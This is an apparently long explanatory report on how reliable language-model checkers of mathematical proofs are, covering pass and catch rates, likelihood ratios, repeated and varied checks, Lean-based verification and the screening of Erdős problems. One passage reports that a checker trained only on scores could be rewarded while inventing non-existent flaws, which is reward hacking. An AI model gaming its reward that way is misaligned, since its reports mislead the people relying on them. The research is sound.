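An earlier step defines the direction perpendicular to the curve as pointing right, but then uses a curvature formula that assumes it points left. Changing a sign would fix this error without affecting the rest of the argument.

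The experts recorded the two types of error separately, but the scoring counts a proof with either type as flawed. A checker that accepts a proof whose only fault is a wrong sign convention is marked as missing a flaw, so some of the misses reported below may not matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the argument works.

### What approvals and objections are worth

The table shows verdict rates, as percentages, for six of the eleven checkers. GPT-5.5-xhigh is OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. The last three columns, calculated from the two rates, show the likelihood ratio of a no-flaw report and the chance that a proof is sound after such a report, starting from a chance of 50% or 10%.

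| Checker | Pass rate | Catch rate | Likelihood ratio | Sound, from 50% | Sound, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 3.0 | 75 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 2.7 | 73 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 1.9 | 66 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 1.8 | 65 | 17 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 1.6 | 61 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 1.6 | 61 | 15 |

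Given 100 sound and 100 flawed proofs, GPT-5.5-xhigh would accept about 79 of the sound ones and 27 of the flawed ones. Claude Opus 4.8 would accept about 96 of the sound ones and 62 of the flawed ones, so its approval is only weak evidence that a proof is sound.

Both starting points are realistic. Kong and colleagues graded the proof-writing half of AdvancedMathBench with a checker they had trained, running it eight times on each proof. GPT-5.5-xhigh solved 48.9% of the qualifying-exam problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro 17.8%, and gpt-oss-120b 2.2%. If one of the weaker models writes a proof at that level and the best checker reports no flaw, the proof is still probably wrong.

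A flag, meaning a rejection of the whole proof, also has a likelihood ratio, which is the catch rate divided by (1 minus the pass rate). A flag multiplies the odds that the proof is flawed by this ratio. The next table uses the same two pools of proofs, one with 50% flawed and the other with 90%.

| Checker | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Flawed, from 50% | Flawed, from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.5 | 91 | 99 |
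| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.2 | 89 | 99 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1 | 89 | 99 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 3.5 | 78 | 97 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.2 | 76 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0 | 66 | 95 |

Opus 4.8 rejects few proofs, but its rejections are usually right. Those rejections would matter most when most proofs are sound. If only 10% of proofs were flawed, a rejection from Opus 4.8 would raise the chance that a proof is flawed to 54%, compared with 28% for a rejection from GPT-5.5-xhigh. Opus 4.8's rejections are worth taking seriously, but its approvals are weak evidence that a proof is sound.

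Chance is unlikely to explain this contrast. Kong and colleagues counted 95 sound proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected and 112 flawed ones that it accepted, so the test contains roughly 450 sound and 420 flawed proofs. With samples of that size, the likelihood ratio of a no-flaw report is probably between 2.5 and 3.5 for GPT-5.5-xhigh and between 1.4 and 1.7 for Opus 4.8. The ratio for an Opus 4.8 flag probably exceeds 6, but this estimate is less certain because the model rejected only about 16 sound proofs.

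Opus 4.8 may also be no worse than GPT-5.5-xhigh at telling sound proofs from flawed ones. Multiplying a checker's two likelihood ratios gives the diagnostic odds ratio, a rough measure from medical statistics of how well the checker separates the two groups, regardless of how readily it reports a flaw. The ratio is about 16 for Opus 4.8 and 10 for GPT-5.5-xhigh, a difference that could be due to chance. The two models may differ mainly in how readily they report flaws.

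### How the choice of proofs affects the rates

These ratios are much lower than the 13.5 that GPT-5 reached on whole solutions in Hard2Verify, although GPT-5.5 is a newer model. One reason is that Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs that are hard to judge. They had a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, read each proof several times and measured how much its verdicts varied. Their measure was entropy. If a share q of the readings accept the proof, the entropy is

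−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q).

The entropy is 0 when all readings agree, 1 when they split evenly, and about 0.54 when one of eight disagrees with the rest. The researchers removed proofs that were trivial to judge and kept plausible ones on which the model's readings disagreed.

On an ordinary pool of proofs, the rates would probably be higher. Suppose half of the sound proofs and half of the flawed ones are easy, and GPT-5.5-xhigh judges 98% of these easy cases correctly. Its pass and catch rates would then be about 88% and 86%, and the likelihood ratio of its no-flaw report would be about 6 instead of 3. But the filter may also have removed some of the hardest cases. If Intern-S2 accepted a proof every time because its flaw was well hidden, the verdicts didn't vary, and the filter could have removed the proof as easy.

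The open model gpt-oss-120b caught 80% of the flawed solutions in Hard2Verify but only 39% here, while its pass rate rose from 88% to 95%. The selection of proofs and the penalty for missing recoverable errors probably explain part of the drop. The prompt format may also contribute, because Hard2Verify's step-by-step questions gave the model many chances to flag an error.

The experts' labels could also make checkers look better than they are. Each expert saw several model-written assessments of the proof and was told not to trust them by default. Any expert who relied on them anyway may have missed the same errors as the models.

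### A more forgiving standard gives similar results

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on university-level proofs without selecting the proofs in this way. Five models tried to solve 272 problems in ten subjects, and 48 experts who had at least taken doctoral-level courses spent more than 1,000 hours grading the results from 0 to 1. A proof gets 0.9 if its only fault is that it leaves some fact unexplained, and 0.75 if it contains one small, isolated mistake. The pass mark is 0.9, so a proof can pass here despite an omission that would make it count as flawed in VerifierBench.

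Seven models graded the same proofs with a marking guide that experts had refined for each problem. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed, and Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, passed 74.8%. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6%, and it also failed 12.3% of the good proofs, the highest rate of the seven models.

The pass rates of the other two follow from the share of all proofs they accepted. If a checker accepts a share a of the whole pool, then, with b, p and c again standing for the base rate, pass rate and catch rate,

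a = b × p + (1 − b) × (1 − c), so p = [a − (1 − b) × (1 − c)] / b.

The experts passed 67.7% of all proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 74.1% of all proofs and an estimated 91% of those the experts passed. Llama 4 Maverick accepted 90.2% and an estimated 98%. The likelihood ratio of a no-flaw report is therefore 2.4 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 1.3 for Llama 4 Maverick; it is 2.2 for DeepSeek-V3. A no-flaw report from GPT-5.2 Pro raises the chance that one of these proofs passes from 68% to 83%, while one from Llama 4 Maverick raises it only to 73%.

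The similarity to the VerifierBench results suggests that the selection of hard cases isn't the only reason for the low ratios there. However, *QEDBench* required the checkers to give a score before justifying it, which may have held them back in a different way because they couldn't write out their working first.

Telling lenient checkers to be stricter made little difference when Gonzalez and colleagues tried it. Their second marking guide penalised the use of advanced theorems without a derivation, but the average score that the checkers gave to Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs fell only from 0.957 to 0.926, and the average for Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs fell from 0.883 to 0.866. Asking for a pass or fail did not remove the leniency either.

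### What the best verdicts missed

Kong and colleagues took the flawed proofs that two checkers had accepted and sorted them by type of error. GPT-5.5-xhigh tied with the same model at a slightly lower reasoning setting for the highest balanced F1 on verdicts. Intern-S2, which was used to select the proofs, has the same published verdict rates as gpt-oss-120b.

| Type of error in the accepted proof | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Intern-S2 |
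|---|---|---|
| Unjustified logical leap | 51 | 100 |
| Computational error | 15 | 32 |
| Incomplete argument | 14 | 45 |
| Misinterpreted problem | 11 | 33 |
| Wrong reference to an earlier step or lemma | 11 | 14 |
| False mathematical fact | 5 | 14 |
| Circular reasoning | 3 | 6 |
| Other | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 112 | 251 |

Almost half of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 112 misses are unjustified leaps. Kong and colleagues group these with circular reasoning, false facts and miscalculations as reasoning errors, which make up 74 of the misses. Another 25 are structural errors, meaning incomplete arguments and wrong references. One incomplete argument is a probability theory proof that takes limits at two points without making sure that the function is continuous there. Nothing on the page looks wrong, so a checker has to remember that continuity is required and notice that the proof never establishes it.

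GPT-5.5-xhigh missed about a third as many incomplete arguments and misinterpreted problems as Intern-S2 did, and about half as many logical leaps. Its advantage seems larger in checking whether a proof covers everything the problem asks for than in checking whether each inference holds. These are only counts of misses, though, and calculating a catch rate for each type of error would also require the number of test proofs that contain it.

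The 11 wrong references are the least serious misses. In the published example, a proof cites step 4 for an equality that it derived in steps 2 and 3. The proof does establish the equality, so many readers would call this a typing error. Leaving out all 11 would raise the likelihood ratio of GPT-5.5-xhigh's no-flaw report only slightly, to about 3.2.

Both checkers rarely accepted a proof whose overall approach was wrong. When GPT-5.5-xhigh wrote proofs itself, it failed on 94 problems. Kong and colleagues attributed 27 of those failures to "wrong proof intent", an error of strategy. None of its 112 misses as a checker was of this type, and only one of Intern-S2's 251 was. Such proofs may be easy to reject, or the selection may have removed most of them before the test.

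### Overstated and fabricated objections

GPT-5.5-xhigh also rejected 95 sound proofs. Kong and colleagues classified 94 of those rejections (98.9%) as over-strict, meaning that the model rejected a valid proof for omitting conventional intermediate steps, handling a boundary case by a different but equivalent convention, or having an inconsequential flaw in presentation. In their example, the model rejects a proof about the stability of a system because the proof uses a standard approximation without repeating its routine derivation.

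This objection is *overstated* because the checker correctly observes that the derivation is missing but wrongly concludes that the proof fails without it. A *fabricated* objection describes a fault that isn't there. For example, the proof about the circle starts by assuming that its description of the curve never has zero speed, so a checker that rejected the proof for lacking that assumption would be fabricating a fault.

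An author can respond to an overstated objection by adding a line, which may make the proof clearer, or can decide that the intended readers don't need one, but a fabricated objection leaves nothing to fix. A reader can often tell the two apart by rereading the passage to see whether the checker described it correctly, before considering whether the complaint is serious.

Intern-S2 rejected only 17 sound proofs. Twelve of those rejections were over-strict, and in the other five the model misunderstood a convention. The published example involves the Borel sets, a large family of sets built up from intervals. The model rejected a proof for starting from closed intervals instead of open ones, although both lead to the same family. An objection like this is closer to a fabrication, because the step is correct as written.

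The instructions to note any plausible but under-justified step and to "judge conservatively" probably encouraged checkers to be too strict. The experts followed a similar rule and could record a small omitted justification as a recoverable error. That made the proof count as flawed, whereas omitting a conventional step did not. So a checker's complaint about a missing line could count as a catch or a false alarm depending on whether the experts thought the line was routine.

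GPT-5.5-xhigh made 207 wrong verdicts. In 51 of them it accepted a leap in the proof, and in 94 it rejected a proof by being too strict. Together these make up 70% of its errors, so its main difficulty was deciding how much justification a step needs.

In one *QEDBench* marking guide, whether a solution passes can depend on what its author seems to have had in mind. The problem is about a network in which every group of exactly half the points is assumed to have many neighbours. The proof has to apply this assumption to a larger group, which is easy to justify: pick half of the points from within the larger group, and their neighbours are also neighbours of the larger group. If a solution omits this remark but its author clearly has it in mind, the guide awards 0.9, a pass. If the author seems to believe that the assumption covers larger groups directly, the guide awards 0.75, a fail. Two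 graders who agree on all of the mathematics could therefore reach different verdicts if they read the author's intention differently.

Whether models scored proofs too high or too low also depended on the subject. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs 0.14 and 0.15 points lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the models penalized proofs for leaving out steps in standard calculations, while the experts accepted these omissions. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max scored proofs 0.36 and 0.30 points too high. Models were also much worse at writing proofs in combinatorics, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 27.3% of problems, compared with 100% in differential equations. A report that a model's combinatorics proof has no flaws therefore deserves less trust, because fewer of these proofs are sound and lenient checkers overrate them.

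### When the reasons count too

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain how fabricated objections can survive training. A checker trained on scores alone could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score "while hallucinating non-existent issues". The researchers added a second model that judges whether the reported issues exist and justify the score. After they trained the checker with this feedback, the average quality of its analyses, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in predicting scores stayed the same.

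For their stricter set of scores, Kong and colleagues compared each checker's list of errors with the experts' notes. An objection matches if it identifies the right step for essentially the right reason. For full credit, a checker must find the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it, without raising false objections. In the example about the circle, a checker that reports only the missing proof of existence gets partial credit because it overlooked the sign convention. A checker that rejects the proof for an unrelated reason gets less credit.

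Under this rule, the eleven models' average score on flawed proofs fell by 12.3 points. GPT-5.5-xhigh fell from 73.3 to 55.1, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 70.6 to 55.8, the highest of any checker under this rule. Because the scores include partial credit, 55.8 does not mean that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right reasons for 55.8% of the flawed proofs. The drop also combines several kinds of failure, since checkers lose credit for fabricated, overstated and omitted errors.

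Opus 4.8's score fell far less than the others', from 37.9 to 35.0. It kept 92% of the credit it had earned for rejecting flawed proofs, while the other models kept 73% to 83%. So when Opus 4.8 rejected a flawed proof, it usually gave reasons close to the experts'. This fits the idea that it objects only when it is fairly sure of a specific fault.

The comparison is somewhat noisy because a model, gpt-oss-120b, did the matching. It caught few flaws as a checker, but comparing two written comments is easier than finding an error in a proof. Pass rates should hardly change under the new rule, since sound proofs have no expert objections to match. Most stayed about the same, but Opus 4.8's fell from 96.4% to 93.8%, so small differences between the two sets of scores may mean little.

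### Do better provers make better checkers?

Being able to prove a theorem should help a model spot a bad proof of it. Kong and colleagues tested this on 31 problems that appear in both the proof-writing and proof-checking halves of their collection. They calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Proving had a correlation of 0.784 with catching flaws, but only 0.214 with the overall checking score.

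The overall score also depends on how often a checker accepts sound proofs, so the most likely explanation is that better provers reject more proofs, both flawed and sound. They catch more real flaws, but rejecting sound proofs cancels much of the gain in their score. This can still help someone who wants to rely on a no-flaw report, because the catch rate affects the likelihood ratio more than the pass rate does. The comparison covers few problems and at most eleven models, so the exact correlations could easily change with a different sample.

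Claude Opus 4.8 is a clear exception in the full results. It had the second-highest score for writing undergraduate-level proofs, 59.0%, but the lowest catch rate of the eleven checkers. The rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.48 with Opus 4.8 included and 0.86 without it. Skill at writing proofs is therefore an unreliable guide to how far to trust a particular model's approval, since a model that writes proofs well may still accept most flawed ones.

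## Repeated checks, trained checkers and formal proof

A single no-flaw report on a university-level proof usually had a likelihood ratio of 3 or less, which leaves considerable doubt. The easiest remedy is to ask the checker again. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied a rule that rejects a proof if any one of several checks reports an error. In the simplest version of this *pessimistic verification*, the same model checks the proof several times, with the same request each time. Many projects already used this method, but according to Huang and colleagues, nobody had rigorously tested it in its own right.

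### Eight checks that make the same mistakes

Kong and colleagues applied the rule to the checker they had trained to grade proofs, and tested it on 94 proofs held out from its training. One pass caught 77.0% of the flawed proofs and accepted 81.4% of the sound ones. Eight passes caught 85.0% and accepted 79.4%. The likelihood ratio of a no-flaw report therefore rose from about 3.5 (0.814 / 0.23) to about 5.3 (0.794 / 0.15). If a proof has an even chance of being sound, approval by one pass raises that chance to 78%, and approval by all eight raises it to 84%.

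Eight independent checks would have done something very different. If each pass had a separate 23% chance of missing any given flaw, the chance that all eight missed it would be

0.23⁸ ≈ 0.000008,

or less than 0.001%. The chance that all eight accepted a sound proof would be

0.814⁸ ≈ 0.19.

Such a checker would almost never approve a flawed proof, but it would reject four out of five sound ones. In the actual test, the miss rate fell only from 23% to 15% and the pass rate hardly changed, so the repeated checks must mostly err on the same proofs.

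The eight passes mostly missed the same flawed proofs. If each pass missed 23% of them on average, the 15% that got past all eight account for about two thirds of all the misses. False alarms overlap even more. A single pass rejected 18.6% of the sound proofs, and at least one of the eight rejected 20.6%, so a sound proof that was rejected at all was rejected by about seven of the eight passes on average. This is surprising, since Kong and colleagues had picked these proofs partly because the untrained version of the same model kept changing its verdict on them. Training seems to have made the checker much more consistent, including in its mistakes.

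The sample is small. The published rates are consistent with a split of 34 sound and 60 flawed proofs. If that is the split, the eight passes missed 9 of the flawed proofs, and the true likelihood ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 10.

In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated checks many more times, on easier material. They had Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, judge 200 short pieces of reasoning about arithmetic, swapped objects and matching brackets, up to 241 times each. On 90 of the 200, it gave the same answer all 241 times. On another 44, the right answer appeared at least once but was never the most common. A single judgment was right 55.7% of the time. A vote repeats any mistake that most judgments make, and a vote over all 241 was right 53.0% of the time.

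### What one dissenting review means

A reader who has run eight checks knows how many were clean, not just whether all of them were. Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, measured how often answers were wrong at each level of agreement between checks. To grade answers from models they were training on textbook proofs, they had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, review each answer eight times with access to a reference solution. An expert who could not see the reviews then judged 600 of the answers. A second expert independently judged 180 of these, and a third settled disagreements.

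The last column below, calculated from the other two, shows the factor by which each result multiplies the odds that an answer is sound.

| Reviews that found no error | Share of all answers (%) | Answers with a substantive error (%) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 42.3 | 7.5 | 12 |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 18.1 | 76.4 | 0.3 |
| 0 of 8 | 31.8 | 96.4 | 0.03 |

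Among answers that draw no objections in eight reviews, 7.5% are flawed, compared with 30.2% of those that draw one. A majority vote would treat both groups alike. The pessimistic rule, which accepts only answers with eight clean reviews, rejects about two sound answers for every flawed one in the single-objection group. Accepting answers with at least seven clean reviews would give a pass rate of about 90% and a likelihood ratio of about 8. Requiring all eight lowers the pass rate to about 79% and raises the ratio to about 12. The better threshold depends on whether accepting a flawed proof or rejecting a sound one does more harm.

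The ratio of 12 is more than twice the one that Kong and colleagues' checker reached with eight passes, but the answers behind it were probably easier to judge. They came from versions of a 30-billion-parameter model, a modest size by 2026 standards, and Fang and colleagues did not select them for being hard to judge. About a quarter of the problems also asked for something other than a proof, often a calculation whose result the checker could compare with the reference solution. For a difficult proof with no reference solution, it is safer to assume the lower ratio.

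Some of the 7.5% may also reflect disagreement about what counts as an error, because the two experts gave the same verdict on 89.4% of the answers they both read. When both rejected an answer, they named the same first faulty step 52.8% of the time, although they were within one step of each other 76.9% of the time. A checker that disagrees with an expert about where a proof first goes wrong may therefore still have read the proof correctly.

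### Asking different questions

If repeated checks miss the same flaws because they all use the same question, varying the question should help more. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, which compared four smaller open models with two leading commercial ones, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models judged human-graded proofs of olympiad-level problems without reference solutions or marking schemes.

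Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the paper concludes that frontier models are not essential for checking proofs. On average, the small models' miss rate was 13.3 percentage points higher than the frontier models', while their rate of rejecting sound proofs was only 1.1 points higher. Balanced accuracy weights the two rates equally, but extra misses weaken a no-flaw report much more than extra rejections do. For someone relying on such a report, the gap between small and frontier models is therefore larger than balanced accuracy suggests.

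Small models were also less consistent. Naik and colleagues asked each model each question three times and counted how often all three verdicts agreed. The small models scored up to about 25 points lower on this measure, so a single approval from one of them is more likely to change on a second attempt.

To see why the small models missed errors, the researchers read the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b. Sometimes the model repeated the faulty reasoning and declared it valid. At other times it supplied the missing argument itself and accepted the proof as if that argument were already there. A reader who knows the subject well can easily do the same, filling the gap without noticing.

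One of the new prompts exploits that second habit by having the model repair the proof and then reject the original if it needed repairs. Others have the model look for counterexamples to each lemma, or check whether each conclusion follows from its premises. Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on Anthropic's models, searched for prompts that would expose the errors in 140 flawed proofs. For 137 of the proofs, at least one of the twelve resulting prompts led gpt-oss-120b to the right error, while the best single prompt did so for 108.

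These results show what the model can find with the right prompt, but they overstate how well it would work for a user. The search tuned the prompts on the same 140 proofs used to test them. GPT-5 Mini wrote the descriptions of the errors, and the researchers inspected 15 of them. gpt-oss-120b then decided whether its own complaints matched those descriptions. When prompted to look for errors, the model also rejects many sound proofs, 37.3% of them in one case, so rejecting a proof whenever any of the twelve prompts leads to an objection would be far too strict.

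Naik and colleagues therefore built a second set of prompts for practical use. The model checks each proof twelve times, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised ones, and the proof is accepted if at least eight checks approve it. On one collection of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, and its rate of agreement with itself from 76.8% to 92.0%. Running the best single prompt twelve times did less well, even with the most favourable voting threshold. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt gave about the same result as an ordinary prompt. Much of the benefit seems to come from checking for different things separately.

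Even with the twelve calls, gpt-oss-120b missed 14% of the flawed proofs in the largest collection, about as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 at its high setting missed 5%. A miss rate of 14% limits the likelihood ratio of a no-flaw report to about 7, and a miss rate of 5% limits it to 20, however often the model passes sound proofs.

A stricter prompt can also lower a model's miss rate without making the model better at mathematics. One of the study's three standard prompts demanded rigorous step-by-step grading and brought the miss rate close to zero for most models, but they then rejected so many sound proofs that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points. A rejection under that prompt is therefore weak evidence of a flaw, though the rare approvals are good evidence that a proof is sound.

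### Training checkers to give real reasons

Developers can also train a model to check proofs. In DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025), Shao and colleagues used *meta-verification*, their name for having a second model check that the reported flaws exist. They then used the checker to train a model that writes proofs, rewarding it for finding and fixing problems in its own work before submitting it. They also labelled new, harder proofs automatically by using more computation for checking, so they could keep improving the checker without human graders. One risk is that repeated checks all miss the same flaw, in which case the proof enters the training data as sound and the checker learns to accept that flaw.

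Kong and colleagues adopted meta-verification in 2026, using expert notes as a reference. They started from Intern-S2, whose inconsistent verdicts had helped to select the proofs, and used gpt-oss-120b to reward the checker for good reasons. In their benchmark, gpt-oss-120b also matched objections to expert notes, and it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time on that task. The table shows how the checker's rates, in percent, changed as they added each element.

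| Checker | Pass rate | Catch rate | Balanced F1 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2 before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 | 1.6 |
| Reward for correct verdicts only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 | 2.0 |
| Reward for correct reasons too | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 2.4 |
| More expert-marked proofs added | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 | 2.8 |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 | 3.5 |
| Eight passes | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 | 5.3 |
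| GPT-5.5-xhigh, for comparison | 63.2 | 80.0 | 70.6 | 3.2 |

Rewarding the checker for good reasons raised its catch rate by 4.8 points over rewarding it for verdicts alone, without lowering its pass rate. In this case, teaching the checker to name real flaws also helped it find them. But the test set had 94 proofs, so the gain amounts to only about three flawed proofs.

The largest change came from balancing the training examples. Most of the expert-marked proofs were flawed, because the researchers had deliberately picked difficult cases, and a checker trained on them rejected too many proofs. Its pass rate fell to 56.8%. Kong and colleagues then had models repair flawed proofs according to the experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as examples of sound work. The pass rate recovered to 81.4%, while the catch rate fell by 2.8 points. Some of the repaired proofs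 probably still had flaws, because the models that vetted them included DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5, which both accept a fair share of flawed proofs.

Before the eight passes, an approval from the trained checker was about as reliable as one from GPT-5.5-xhigh, a much stronger model in general, and the trained checker rejected far fewer sound proofs. However, it had an advantage because its training proofs answered problems from the same collection as the test proofs. The test proofs were new to it, but it may have seen other attempts at some of the same problems.

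### Self-review and a reviewer from another family

Using a different model is another way to make checks less alike. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, compared three reviewers on the same 100 olympiad problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted each problem once and got 52 right. Each reviewer accepted or rejected every solution, and Gemini then had one chance to revise the rejected ones. The problems all had numerical answers that a program could mark, so the comparison tests whether a reviewer spots a wrong answer, not whether it spots a bad proof.

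| Reviewer | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Correct after revision | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (itself) | 18 of 52 | 41 of 48 | 58 | 4.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b (another family) | 1 of 52 | 27 of 48 | 64 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (weak) | 0 of 52 | 2 of 48 | 52 | 1.0 |

When Gemini reviewed its own work, it rejected 18 of its correct answers, or 35%. It changed three of those to wrong answers and left the other 15 alone. In one case, it rejected the correct answer, 17, because of a mistaken argument about circles through points of a triangle, and changed it to 7.

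The reviewer from another model family found fewer errors than self-review did, but 27 of its 28 rejections were justified. Revision after its comments fixed 12 answers and made no correct answers wrong, while revision after self-review fixed 9 and made 3 wrong. The difference in final score, 64 with the other reviewer and 58 with self-review, could be due to chance, but the difference in unjustified rejections is too large to be.

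The outside reviewer was therefore the better choice for improving answers, but its approvals were less reliable. Of the 41 answers that Gemini approved on review, 34 (83%) were correct, compared with 51 of the 72 (71%) that gpt-oss-20b approved. Approval from a more suspicious reviewer is stronger evidence that an answer is correct, though its unfounded objections waste the author's time.

That second comparison is uncertain. A usage limit cut off 16 of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and Tanveer counted them as approvals. If all 16 were reviews of wrong answers, excluding them would raise the model's likelihood ratio to about 6, above Gemini's. The reviewers also saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which may explain some of the odd objections. Gemini's harshness towards its own solutions is not a general pattern, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient with its own steps in Hard2Verify.

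The weak reviewer couldn't solve the problems and accepted almost everything, so its approval gave no useful evidence that a solution was correct. It endorsed one wrong solution in fluent detail, praising the calculation that led to an answer of 6 when the correct answer was 133.

### What a proof assistant certifies

All of these methods still depend on a language model's judgment. A proof assistant is a program that checks formal proofs, regardless of how persuasive they sound. In Lean, which is widely used, the user writes a statement and a proof, and Lean's core program accepts the proof only if it establishes exactly that statement. Acceptance leaves very little doubt that the formal statement follows from its assumptions and the definitions it uses, but it doesn't show that the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the original proof.

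A language model usually translates the proof into Lean, and it can make errors such as dropping a condition, reversing an implication, or replacing a claim with a weaker one. Suppose a proof says that a function is bounded because it is continuous on a closed interval. If the translation also assumes that the function has a largest and a smallest value, Lean will accept a proof that the function is bounded without checking that this follows from continuity. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from a contradiction.

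FaithSieve, the system that Wang and colleagues built, tries to guard against this. A model splits a proof into small inferences, picks out the suspicious ones and translates them into Lean. Before trying to prove a translation, the system scores its faithfulness as

√(P × C) × H,

where P measures how well the translation keeps the premises, C how well it keeps the conclusion, and H whether it keeps the overall meaning, including the direction of the implication. Each lies between 0 and 1, so one very low value sinks the whole score. If the translation passes, the system tries to prove the statement, or to disprove it if it looks wrong. Failing to find a proof in time counts as inconclusive, since a true statement can be hard to prove.

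A language model assigns these scores too, so the faithfulness test is another fallible checker. Two experts reviewed 135 translations and judged 115 faithful and 20 unfaithful. The test had accepted 105 of the faithful ones and 13 of the unfaithful ones, so it was only about 1.4 times as likely to accept a faithful translation as an unfaithful one. Most accepted translations were faithful mainly because most of the 135 were. The 13 unfaithful translations it accepted had extra assumptions, weakened conclusions, or statements so trivial that proving them meant nothing.

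One of the paper's examples shows how little a formal proof can establish. A solution derives the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 and concludes that a = 4/3. Lean confirmed that this is wrong. The accompanying explanation then gives the correct value as 4/5, but adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a is 8/5. This error doesn't affect the formal proof, which established only that a isn't 4/3 and didn't cover the explanation.

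Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve, which uses GPT-5.4 for its language-model steps, on 350 olympiad-style and 200 university-level proofs. They compared it with GPT-5.4 reading the same proofs on its own. The rates are percentages.

| Proofs | Checker | Pass rate | Catch rate | Likelihood ratio of a no-flaw report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | GPT-5.4 alone | 78.4 | 95.9 | 19 |
| Olympiad | FaithSieve | 90.8 | 95.9 | 22 |
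| University | GPT-5.4 alone | 83.1 | 94.3 | 15 |
| University | FaithSieve | 93.1 | 91.4 | 11 |

Formal evidence more than halved the false alarms but didn't reduce the misses, which stayed at 8 on the olympiad proofs and rose from 4 to 6 on the university ones. A no-flaw report was about as strong a sign of a sound proof with Lean as without it. The ratios are high for both checkers, probably because GPT-4o, an old and much weaker model, wrote the proofs, and its errors are easier to spot.

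FaithSieve was better than GPT-5.4 alone at finding where a proof goes wrong. It correctly identified the first faulty step, or correctly found that there was none, in 81.4% of olympiad proofs, compared with 72.3% for GPT-5.4 alone. When the researchers loosened the test of whether formal translations were faithful to the proof, FaithSieve's score fell to 70.9%, slightly below GPT-5.4 alone, so bad translations can be worse than no formal evidence. In a separate test on 50 problems, FaithSieve used about 137 times as much text per problem as the plain reading.

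Lean helps more with false alarms than with misses. If a model wrongly flags a valid step, a formal proof can show that the step is valid. But a flaw that the model never flags may never reach Lean, since FaithSieve sends only about a third of the inferences for closer checking. Lean may also confirm a true but badly justified step by proving it with a different argument. In the invented proof about four consecutive numbers, the product is divisible by 8, so Lean could verify that claim even though the reason given for it was wrong. Wang and colleagues split proofs into small inferences partly to avoid this problem, but that works only if the translation keeps the stated reason as part of the claim.

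Formalising an entire theorem and its proof gives much stronger assurance. A reader then only has to check that the formal statement and its definitions match the intended theorem, without following the argument itself. The original prose proof could still be flawed, because the formal one may have filled a gap that the author left open.

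## Research mathematics: proofs approved by a model and then read by experts

Formalising a research proof can take experts months or years, even with help from AI, according to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. Screening many new proofs quickly therefore requires a checker that reads ordinary mathematical prose. On open problems, the checker has no reference solution, and most attempts are likely to fail. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) screened answers this way in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* and published how many were left at each stage.

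### From 700 problems to 13 solutions

Thomas Bloom's website ErdosProblems.com lists more than 1,100 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues gave the 700 problems then marked as open on the site to Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system built on the Gemini Deep Think model. One part of Aletheia writes an answer and another part checks it. If the checker finds a critical flaw, the system starts again. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, this continues until the checker approves an answer or the system reaches a preset limit on calls to the model.

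The checker approved answers to 212 problems, and a team of mathematicians then read them. Most of the mathematicians were not specialists in the relevant area. They worked quickly, sacrificing some accuracy, to produce a list of 27 candidates for specialists to examine closely.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems tried | 700 |
| Answers the checker approved | 212 |
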